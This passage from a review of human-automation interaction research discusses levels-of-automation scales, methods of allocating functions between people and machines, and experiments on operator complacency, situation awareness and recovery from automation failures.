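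The oil industry's experience was similar. A technical group on automated drilling had discussed the 1978 scale and a later one over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, the group's speaker, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Chapman explained that the group considered it an abstraction unfit for designing drilling automation.

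The airline evidence is stronger than the workshop evidence because it comes from use over time and includes a reason for the failure. But those airlines had ranked combinations of equipment, not the stages of a single decision, so their experience counts more against levels in general than against the narrower 1978 scale. Silence at a workshop is weak evidence, although five or six meetings should have been enough to find an obvious use if there was one.

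Jamieson and Skraaning also list questions that came up when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants. Should operators deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all? Should one member of the crew communicate with the automation, or should everyone share that job? They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels, and assigning a level to every decision in the plant would not answer them.

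Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gives detailed information and simple filtering, and they rate it at level 2. The other, which they rate at level 3, is more graphical and has a search program that narrows the choices. Military users generally found the detailed display too much work, but felt that the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem fully. The designers needed to know which details to keep, and the displays differed in format as well as level, so choosing a level between 2 and 3 would not resolve these complaints.

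### The exchange of 2018

Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to a 2018 article by David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University, which opened a discussion in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he defended levels as "handy" and as the best researchers could offer designers until something replaced them. He wanted finer descriptions of how each level affects a person's performance, workload and awareness.

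Kaber illustrated his point with the levels for automated cars published by SAE, an engineering standards body. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he wanted level 3, conditional automation, to involve more human activity than SAE's definition does, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system. A fuller description like this would at least tell a designer what the driver is supposed to do.

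Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would fix the predictions. They counted only four studies with participants other than students among the 18 in a leading analysis, and those four showed no consistent pattern. They suspected that the concept of levels was itself faulty, and mocked the plea for patience by calling levels "a 65-year old infancy". That figure counts from a 1951 list of what people and machines do well. The ten-level scale was 40 years old at the time, but that is still long enough to expect results.

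They were right that having no replacement is no reason to trust a poor prediction. It is a better reason to keep the ten levels as a vocabulary, since people still need words for the difference between approval and a veto.

Sheridan conceded more in his reply than Kaber did. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also cited the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as levels that didn't suit their context. EE World Online reports that he thought making a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected people to keep designing large systems mostly through experience, art, and trial and error.

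This answers the criticism that the scale fails as a design method, because Sheridan didn't claim it was one. It also casts doubt on any rival method that is supposed to calculate the right division of work. It is a weaker answer to Jamieson and Skraaning, who objected to what other researchers had built on the scale.

Wickens took a position between refinement and replacement. According to *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), he argued for a broader measure, the degree of automation, which is the overall amount that results from automating different stages of the work to different levels. He thought the models needed simplifying in some respects and elaborating in others, because people's responses don't change smoothly from level to level. One would expect a jump between approval and veto, because doing nothing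 blocks the computer's action when approval is required but allows it when the person only has a veto.

An overall degree of automation is useful for comparing two designs when one automates more of everything than the other, but less useful when each automates more of a different function. For example, one design may choose the action but wait for approval, while another leaves the choice to a person but then acts without supervision. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give choosing and acting.

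In the same review, Kaber recommended using levels of automation at the early concept stage to identify feasible ways of dividing the work and to predict how the system would turn out. For detailed design, he recommended his fuller descriptions of the levels, again with predicted outcomes, alongside other methods such as Johnson and colleagues' approach to coordinating people and machines. He left Johnson and colleagues' analysis of interdependence for later, when prototypes are tested. The inconsistent experimental results cast doubt on the predictions but have less bearing on using levels to list possible ways of dividing the work.

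### High automation with high human control

On the ten-level scale, the person loses control as the computer gains it, until the levels differ only in how much the person is told. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in 2020 that it is a mistake to assume this trade-off. He drew a diagram with human control on one axis and computer automation on the other. A piano has high human control and little automation, while an airbag has the reverse. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for high levels of both, and gave the digital camera as an example. The camera sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings.

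Tani's compensation for a drifting table took over part of the arm's movement from the operator, but it cut the largest tracing errors by more than half. Automation and human control increased together in the sense that adding automation brought the pen closer to where the operator wanted it.

"Control" here means being able to get the intended result. It can also mean having a say over what the machine does, and in that sense the operator gave up some control. If the computer had predicted the table's movement wrongly, the arm would have moved in a way nobody ordered, and the operator would have needed a way to notice the error and switch off the compensation. Shneiderman's high-control corner therefore depends on these safeguards, and his diagram has no units to show how much of them is enough.

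The test worked because the person and the computer controlled different things. When their choices conflict over a single action, such as cutting the snagged line now, only one choice can be carried out, so one of them must have final authority over that decision, as the 1978 scale assumes. Shneiderman is right about systems made up of many decisions, and his view conflicts with the scale only if someone uses it to rate a whole system.

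Shneiderman and the advocates of interdependence both reject a single scale, but they disagree about how machines should work with people. Johnson and colleagues want machines that work more like teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, cites Shneiderman among the critics who fear that treating machines as teammates could weaken human oversight. Xu accepts collaboration between people and AI systems, provided people keep the leading role and ultimate authority.

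### Uses that survive

The scale works best as a vocabulary for one decision under stated conditions. A designer could use it to write down what the undersea vehicle may do, as in this invented specification:

| Action | While the link works | After 10 minutes without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Level 7 | Level 7, with the report sent when contact returns |
| Back out the way it came | Level 6, with 60 seconds to veto | Level 7, with the report sent when contact returns |
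| Cut the line | Level 5 | Level 7, but only if the battery is down to its reserve |

Writing the rules this way makes the designer decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. It also gives operators and engineers a short way to compare alternatives early in a project, which is close to one of the uses Kaber recommended. The time limits and conditions have to appear beside the level numbers, because "level 6" alone covers both a 60-second veto and a 2-second one.

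The scale can't justify giving the vehicle a single rating, planning to raise that rating each year, or claiming that one design is safer because its rating is lower. The specification also doesn't establish that 60 seconds is long enough to judge whether the way out is clear. The designer would have to test that with operators.

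## Deciding which functions to automate

Function allocation is the design decision about which functions people perform and which machines perform. A level of automation describes the result of that decision. A function can be as small as keeping a gripper level or as large as searching a wreck. The Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation*, a reference page for designers, lists considerations that include error rates, fatigue, cost, ethics and whether people want to do the job. Designers can rarely weigh all of these for every function, so simpler rules are attractive.

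### Three rules and what they assume

One rule is to give each function to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. Sometimes the choice is obvious. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, describe experimental aircraft so unstable that they need second-to-second corrections that no pilot could make. The rule assumes that a designer can compare people and machines one function at a time, and that the comparison will still hold when conditions change. It also assumes that splitting the work doesn't make either side worse at its share.

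Another rule is to automate whatever a machine can do and leave the rest to people. This assumes that the remaining tasks form a job that a person can do well. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is much stricter. It permits automation only where it improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, awareness or own performance. Taken literally, this would rule out a lot of automation, because most automation reduces someone's involvement.

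People who expect to automate everything may also give little thought to the work that will remain. In 1970, American military staff in Vietnam assured Parsons, a human factors specialist, that computers would soon translate masses of technical documents into Vietnamese. Many years later, he found the Pan-American Health Organization using machine translation, with a human translator correcting the output. He blamed the delay in combining the two on the belief that people and automation shouldn't mix.

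Sheridan's rule is to automate what people understand and can predict. It assumes that designers know the limits of their understanding and that the supervisor can handle situations beyond those limits.

The rules can lead to different choices for the same task. On SUPERMAN, an operator with force feedback removed a nut faster than the program did, so a designer who compared speeds would leave the job to the operator. A designer who automated everything possible would use the program. So would one who followed Sheridan's rule, because the steps are predictable once the gripper is on the nut. Sheridan's rule is harder to apply to a leak detector trained on thousands of recordings. The detector may find leaks reliably although nobody can explain how, and the rule doesn't specify whether being able to predict its results is enough.

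### The Fitts list

The comparison rule is usually traced to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. It contains 11 statements about who does what better, now known as the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it in full. In shortened form:

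| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
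| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Machines have since overtaken people on much of the left-hand side. The low-light cameras of the 1970s were already better than the eye at detecting faint light. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), a study for the US Army, treated storing and recalling information in large databases as plainly a job for the machine. The 1951 report noted that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, but machine learning now does roughly that. De Winter and Dodou add that by 2011 computers could beat people at face recognition and lip-reading under certain circumstances, and that statistical predictions compete with expert judgement.

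They still considered improvisation and keeping track of the overall situation human work, but they wrote before today's AI agents existed. No entry has moved from the right-hand side to the left.

The 1951 list compared people with "present-day machines" and came with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines would do later. An outdated entry therefore doesn't show that the list was wrong in 1951, but it makes the list a poor guide for anyone who copies it into a new design.

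### Are people and machines comparable?

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in the list were correct and objected to the comparison itself. De Winter and Dodou quote the core of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms.
2. Once the work has such a description, engineers can build a machine to do it, and usually a better one.
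3. The comparison therefore always ends by removing the person.
4. But people are flexible and inconsistent, while machines are consistent and inflexible, so designers should treat them as complementary and let each supply what the other lacks.

Fitts had noticed the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if we can't build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows we don't yet understand how the person does it. He also called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

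The first step of Jordan's argument is its weak point. Brooks timed people and a program removing the same nut without any theory of how people do it, so results can be compared without describing the person as a machine. Machine learning also weakens the link Fitts drew between understanding a human skill and reproducing it, since engineers can train a system to recognise faces without knowing how people do so. These objections don't refute Jordan's fourth step, because two parties can be comparable at each function and still do best together when one notices what the other misses.

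In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) object to the idea that a machine can replace a person in one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", refers to lists like Fitts's.) A small example is SUPERMAN's sampling task, where having the computer carry the blocks led to wrong-button errors that a table of who carries blocks better would not have predicted.

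They therefore want designers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together". That is a good question, but someone still has to decide whether the computer will carry the blocks. The objection is a better reason to examine the whole job after each change than to stop allocating functions.

### A comparison that changed with the workload

Chinnis and colleagues tested whether the better performer stays the better one. Inexperienced subjects watched simulated aircraft approach and had to identify each as friendly or hostile. Five cues helped to tell them apart. The computer used four, and the subjects had to learn the fifth for themselves. The experiment compared four arrangements:

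- Manual: the subject identified every aircraft.
- Screening: the computer directed the subject to the aircraft whose cues conflicted most.
- Override: the computer identified every aircraft, and the subject could reverse its decisions.
- Automatic: the computer identified every aircraft alone.

Every arrangement that included a person did better than the computer alone when few aircraft were approaching, but only screening kept the full benefit of having a person when there were many. Subjects who could override any decision had to work out for themselves which ones deserved attention, and they presumably had no time for this under a heavy load.

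This was a small pilot study, and the researchers gave people an advantage by withholding one cue from the computer. The finding about heavy loads is more informative, because people had this advantage in all three arrangements but could use it fully in only one. A designer who compared only how well people and computers identify aircraft would have missed the best arrangement, in which the computer chose where the person should look.

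### Why the list has lasted

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, meant to explain how designers divide work rather than tell them how to do it. They judge it by six criteria: plausible assumptions, consistency with existing knowledge, ease of understanding, simplicity, agreement with the data, and applicability to new cases.

Their best evidence is that the Fitts list matches how real systems divide work. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly handle routine control and data collection, while people diagnose, plan and decide. They also argue that the alternatives have faults. Detailed mathematical models apply to narrow problems and can need elaborate calculations even for simple tasks, and theories of complementarity give no definite answer about whether to automate a function. They cite a 1997 review which found that the Fitts list, or a variant of it,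 was still the most widely used allocation method.

This explains the list's popularity well, but a simple list could stay popular without being right. The claim that it extends to new cases is also weaker than it looks. De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the 11 entries may no longer hold, and rely instead on the general principle that designers automate a function when machines surpass people at it. Hardly any observation could refute this, because anyone can explain a newly automated function by saying that machines must now be better at it. De Winter and Dodou make a similar complaint about theories of complementarity, which they call relatively immune to scientific scrutiny. If the list only explains decisions that designers have already made, someone designing a new vehicle still needs a method for choosing which functions to automate.

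### Four functions, each with its own level

The best-known method of this kind came from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They accepted, two years before Dekker and Woods's article, that automation changes human activity and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. Their model divides a system's work into four functions, which correspond to a simple picture of how a person senses, interprets, decides and acts:

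- Information acquisition: sensing and collecting data. The operator can aim a camera by hand, or a computer can keep it pointed at the gripper.
- Information analysis: working out what the data mean or what will happen next. Verplank's predictor display automated this by calculating where the vehicle would be.
- Decision and action selection: choosing what to do. The ten-level scale fits this function best.
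- Action implementation: carrying out the choice, as NUT-OFF did when it unscrewed a nut.

Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. SUPERMAN was highly automated only in carrying out the action, while Verplank's display was highly automated only in analysis. A single number for each system would not show this difference.

The procedure for choosing the levels starts with a proposal and revises it:

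1. Decide which of the four functions to automate, and give each a provisional level.
2. Predict how the design will affect the person's performance. The main concerns are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (trusting the automation too much to check it) and loss of skill. If the effects are bad, change the levels.
3. Examine how reliable the automation is and what its wrong decisions or actions would cost. Change the levels again if necessary.
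4. If these changes alter the person's work, go back to the second step.

Parasuraman and colleagues call the effects on people the primary criteria, and reliability and the consequences of errors secondary. Designers still have to apply the secondary criteria, because a design that is pleasant to supervise may be too dangerous to use.

### Closing a leaking valve

Suppose an oil installation 1,500 metres underwater has 20 valves, and one is leaking. A vehicle without a cable has to find the leak, identify the valve and close it. It has an underwater microphone, a chemical sensor, a camera and an arm, and communicates over a slow acoustic link like that of Verplank's simulated vehicle. The figures that follow are invented.

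The designer first proposes high automation throughout. The vehicle searches by itself, the computer identifies the leaking valve, and the vehicle closes it. The decision is automated at level 7, since the vehicle reports only after it has closed the valve.

This design keeps the operator's workload low but does badly on the other human criteria. If the arm jams, the operator has to take over without having seen the installation. After dozens of correct reports, the operator may stop reading them carefully, and operators who never close a valve by hand will be slow when they have to. So the designer has the operator choose which area to search first and the vehicle send a still picture of each suspect valve. The computer now ranks the valves and shows its readings instead of giving only a name. Operators also close one valve by hand during each routine inspection. The decision stays at level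 7 for now.

Next come reliability and the cost of errors. The alternative to level 7 is level 5, at which the operator must approve the closure. Assume that:

- checking takes the operator 5 minutes, during which the valve keeps leaking;
- the operator catches 90 percent of the computer's wrong identifications and never rejects a correct one;
- closing the wrong valve shuts down a healthy well, which the company considers as bad as 300 minutes of leaking.

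The vehicle has to search again after any mistake, whoever discovers it, so the comparison leaves that time out. With *p* as the share of identifications that the computer gets wrong, the expected costs are:

level 7 = *p* × 300

level 5 = 5 + *p* × 10% × 300

| Computer's error rate | Level 7 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |

With good sensors, the vehicle should close the valve without asking the operator. If worse sensors raise the error rate to 10 percent, it should ask first. The two designs cost the same at an error rate of about 1.9 percent.

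The worse sensors affect other functions as well:

| Function | 1% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the operator picks an area, and the vehicle searches it and sends stills | Medium: the operator also aims the camera for a second look |
| Analysing it | High: the computer ranks the valves | Medium: the computer shows each sensor's reading separately and marks disagreements |
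| Selecting the action | Level 7 | Level 5 |
| Carrying it out | High: a program turns the valve until the resistance rises | High, as before |

The last row stays the same because the arm relies on its force sensor, which is still working. The operator needs the second look with the camera to catch 90 percent of the errors, because it provides evidence besides the faulty readings. An operator who saw only those readings might catch none, and approval would then take 5 + 30 = 35 minutes, which is worse than letting the computer act alone.

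Aiming the camera through a slow link is also laborious, so the designer has to return to the human criteria and reassess the operator's workload. The operator's check may take longer than 5 minutes, in which case approval would be worthwhile only at a higher error rate.

### What the designer still has to judge

Parasuraman and colleagues say their model gives "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate, but the arithmetic in the valve example is objective only after someone has chosen the figures. The 300-minute figure reflects a judgment about how much pollution is as bad as losing a well's output for a time. If closing the wrong valve counted as 1,000 minutes, the loss would be equivalent to 10 minutes at level 7 and 6 minutes at level 5, even with the good sensors, so requiring the operator's approval would become worthwhile. An oil company and a nearby fishery could agree on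 every measurement and still choose different levels.

The human criteria are harder to combine because workload, awareness, complacency and skill have no common unit. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) describes a "tradeoff model". A designer who makes a trade-off has to decide how much loss of awareness a lighter workload is worth. The designer also has to predict these effects before the system exists, which requires evidence from trials with similar automation.

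The four functions sometimes overlap. An operator who is unsure about a valve might turn it slightly and watch whether the leak weakens, which is both an action and a way of gathering information. If the vehicle carries out actions with a high level of automation, the operator might not be able to turn the valve only slightly. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

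Designers can use the procedure to reject a bad proposal, but they still have to think of a good one. The four functions would not lead them directly to the screening arrangement that worked best in the air-defence experiment. Parsons quotes Sheridan himself, who thought in 1987 that the split between manual and computer control "probably must be decided in each new context".

Parsons adds that other people have often decided the division of labour before a human factors analyst can propose one. For example, if the oil company has already bought a vehicle whose arm runs only stored programs, the operator can't practise closing valves by hand, whatever the analyst recommends.

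## What automation does to the person left in charge

The operators in the leaking-valve example could become careless, lose track of the work and get out of practice. Researchers use separate terms for these problems because a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Awareness, complacency and being out of the loop

Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The operator of the valve vehicle needs to notice that the arm has stopped, understand that it has jammed, and foresee that its motor will overheat.

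Complacency is trusting automation too much to check it. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, cite the crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 on take-off from Detroit in 1987, which only one person on board survived. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats for take-off. They relied on a system to warn them if the setting was wrong, and the warning failed to sound.

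The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes a person monitoring automation respond slowly or wrongly when asked to take over. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. One engine gradually failed, and the autopilot corrected for it so well that the pilot didn't notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

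A conscientious operator can lack awareness because the display doesn't show the arm's motor temperature. If nothing fails, a complacent operator can go for years without causing harm. An operator who knows exactly why the arm has jammed may be too out of practice to free it.

Complacency also depends on what else the person has to do. In 1993 Parasuraman and two colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them in both conditions. Some apparent complacency may therefore be a sensible choice to attend to other tasks, and calling it excessive trust requires a standard for how much checking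 is enough.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator therefore has to monitor the automation and, if it fails, take over or call someone who can.
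3. People are poor at watching for something that hardly ever happens.
4. Manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use.
5. A person who hasn't been controlling the process doesn't know its present state well enough to make good decisions quickly.
6. Takeovers happen when something is wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary work.
7. Automation therefore gives the operator a job that only someone already in control could do well.

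Step 1 is an empirical claim about designers, and Bainbridge gives no figures for it. Step 2 describes the arrangement she criticises. Steps 3 to 5 are empirical claims about people. Step 6 is mostly reasoning about what an emergency involves, and it has exceptions. After a collision on SUPERMAN, for example, the arm waited for the operator.

For step 3, Bainbridge relies on experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published around 1950, and concludes that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if little happens. This somewhat overstates the result, because Mackworth's subjects, who watched a pointer for occasional double jumps, still noticed about three-quarters of them after the first half-hour. But those jumps came a dozen times every half-hour, while a reliable plant may go years between failures. Making operators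 keep a log doesn't solve the problem either. Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's evidence for step 4 is indirect. Several studies had compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process to a new setting. The experienced operators made few adjustments and reached the target smoothly, while the others overshot and swung back and forth around it. She infers that an expert who has only monitored for a long time comes to resemble a beginner. That is plausible, but a comparison between different people can't show how fast one person's skill fades. She was also concerned that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skill, because they would not have controlled the process manually as the operators of her day had.

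Evidence for step 5 comes from manually controlled plants, where operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person monitoring an automated system who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time to prepare.

Bainbridge describes another difficulty, which would remain even if the monitor never got bored. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, but that is true only where checking a decision is as hard as making it. For example, an operator who couldn't calculate the arm's joint angles can still see whether the nut has come off.

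She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators may have disliked monitoring, but manual control also gave them the practice she argued they needed.

### Thirty students and ten levels

Kaber and Endsley tested which parts of a job people can hand to automation and still take back. Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students had to eliminate each box before it reached the centre. There were always too many boxes, so the students had to plan which ones to eliminate.

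The experiment used a ten-level scale of its own, which assigns four functions to the person, the computer or both: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. These five levels matter most for the results:

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
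| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation "failed" three times, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

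Students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, and missed the fewest under the rigid system and automated decision making. After a failure, however, if they had been using batch processing or automated decision making, they took longest to recover and then worked worst by hand. Both levels let them queue boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley think the students were busy with future boxes when they had to take over the current ones.

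The awareness results fit the usual account less well. In awareness, the levels of automation differed only in how well students understood the state of the task, and students understood it better when the computer made the selection or shared in it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also reports lower workload when the computer made these decisions. A person with less to decide may have more attention left for the screen. Under automated decision making, students therefore understood the task relatively well but recovered poorly, so understanding was evidently not enough to get them working again quickly.

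If the 120 trials were spread evenly, each level had only six trials with failures. The computer also gave up control openly, so the experiment measured how people recover from a failure. A person at a real plant may first have to detect the failure.

### Pooling the experiments

By 2013 there were enough such experiments to combine. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe how they used 18 studies to test a general prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

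The studies used very different tasks, so the 2014 analysis compared only rankings. Within each study, it ranked the designs from least to most automated, ranked their results from lowest to highest, and measured how well the two orders agreed. The measure is +1 if the more automated design scores higher in every pair and −1 if it scores lower in every pair. With three designs and no ties, −0.33 means that the more automated design scores lower in two pairs and higher in one.

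| Measure | Studies | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation's benefit in routine operation is fairly consistent, but its drawbacks are less so. Five studies found that operators' awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The workload trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

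The results of two robot-arm studies were close to the prediction. Kaber, Onal and Endsley used a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear material. More automation came with somewhat better routine work (+0.32), lower workload (−0.78), poorer awareness (−0.63) and poorer manual work after a failure (−0.41). Li, Wickens and colleagues simulated the control of a robotic arm in space, and each step up in automation came with better routine work, lower workload and poorer awareness. This perfect agreement in rank shows only the order of the designs, and the differences between them could still be modest.

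The analysis's best-known finding comes from six studies comparing automation that helps people understand a situation with automation that chooses the action for them. In these studies, the agreement between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the agreement with performance after a failure reached −0.90. This suggests that people stay readier to take over if they keep choosing actions themselves. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is much less reliable than it looks.

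In an Australian experiment published in 2019 by Monica Tatasciore and colleagues, students tracked the positions and behaviour of ships around a simulated submarine. Some had a low degree of automation, which gathered and analysed information, and others had a high degree, which recommended decisions. Students with the high degree performed better and had a lower workload than those with the low degree, with no further loss of awareness. Both groups managed to return to manual work when the automation stopped late in the task or gave wrong advice.

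### Licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator

Most of the pooled studies used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped the crews follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked manually and with three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close.

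Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' measured awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what was predicted. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure, and concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the stuck valve was a failure of the plant, not of the procedure system, which kept working. A crew with a better aid for managing faults ought to manage a fault at least as well, so the result tells us little about what happens when the aid itself fails. This is a good defense of the lumberjack effect, but not of Bainbridge's prediction. She expected people who had been out of the control loop to do badly in abnormal conditions generally, which would include a stuck valve.

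Critics also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were at that moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the rise in measured awareness is not good evidence that the crews knew more about the plant's condition.

The sample was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If crews mishandle a certain failure 20 percent of the time, there is a 17 percent chance (0.8⁸) that all eight will handle it correctly, so a sample this small could easily miss a real decline in performance. The sample size doesn't explain why awareness appeared to rise, though, so the case for doubting that result depends on the objection to the measure.

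The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It could still have shown that more automation worsens performance during failures, but it didn't. In their own ratings, the crews did report more problems associated with being out of the loop when there was more automation, as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance hadn't changed. Experienced operators might have sensed a difference that the test was too small to detect, or they might have been repeating what everyone in their trade believes about automation.

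Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts before this experiment. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists simulator studies of automation going back to 1997, most of them done at a laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme. One result was that the effect of a handheld device on people's understanding of the process depended on their role in the crew, which tests of students working alone can't show. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody should expect to deduce from laboratory data how people will perform in complex systems.

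That claim is stronger than one disputed null result can support. Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still an open question whether the effect holds in complex real work.

Student experiments and full-scope simulator studies have different strengths, but neither reproduces a quiet night shift after years in the job. A student experiment can stage many failures and isolate the feature that causes trouble, but it can't show skill fading over years because its subjects have only just learned the task. A full-scope simulator lets researchers observe experienced crews working together, but it is expensive, few crews are available, and those crews expect something to go wrong.

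### Remedies that people have tried

One remedy is to leave the choice of action to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual work with two degrees of automation in a task where pilots find a target and release a weapon. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled the release, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation and tracked more accurately than in fully manual work. This supports keeping people involved, though responding quickly during normal operation doesn't show that a pilot would take over well from the automation.

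Endsley and Kaber found that students recovered better if they had helped carry out the actions, and understood the task better if the computer helped choose them. A designer told only to "keep the person in the loop" would not know which of these to prefer. The 2014 analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so a medium level isn't automatically a safe compromise.

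Another remedy is to give the work back to the operator from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. In 1996 Parasuraman and two colleagues tested a similar approach in their flight simulation. People who had to watch the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment later caught more of the automation's failures than people whose automation had run throughout.

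The experiment tested a remedy for complacency over an hour or two, which is too short to tell a company whether ten minutes a shift preserves skill for years. It may also matter which function switches between the person and the computer. In simulated air traffic control, people adapted better when automation switched on and off for gathering information or carrying out actions than when it did so for the thinking in between. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) treats such switching mainly as a way to manage workload, and relies on intermediate levels of automation to keep people aware.

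Designers' preferred remedy is better displays, but the evidence for them is limited. According to NASA slides, transparent automation, which lets people see what it is doing, can reduce the problems that arise when it fails. The 2014 analysis found no such benefit across its studies, though it had too few studies to rule one out.

Bainbridge warns that a display suited to normal running can hide the start of an abnormal condition. Automatic control can also hide a fault, as it did on the 747, by correcting for it until it is too big to correct. She therefore wanted automatic systems to detect when their own corrections were unusual, and to fail obviously. On the 747, that would have meant an alert that the autopilot was steering unusually hard to one side. She also wondered whether an easily understood display might leave operators knowing less about the plant, because they never have to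 think about it.

None of these remedies controls what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that when drivers took up other tasks, they were less aware than in manual driving. The authors think this matters most in highly automated cars, because drivers can look away from the road, whereas with cruise control they still have to watch it. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to pool the studies of partly automated cars because the findings on workload and on glances away from the road were still mixed.

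### Failures that are rare or new

Endsley and Kaber's automation failed three times in ten minutes. That rate would be unacceptable in a real system, and users would not have been surprised by a fourth failure. Surprise is hard to study because each participant can be truly surprised only once. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people recover from failures they half expect than about how they recover from a first failure after five years of reliable operation. The vigilance results and the accidents suggest that people recover less well from rare failures, but they don't show how much less.

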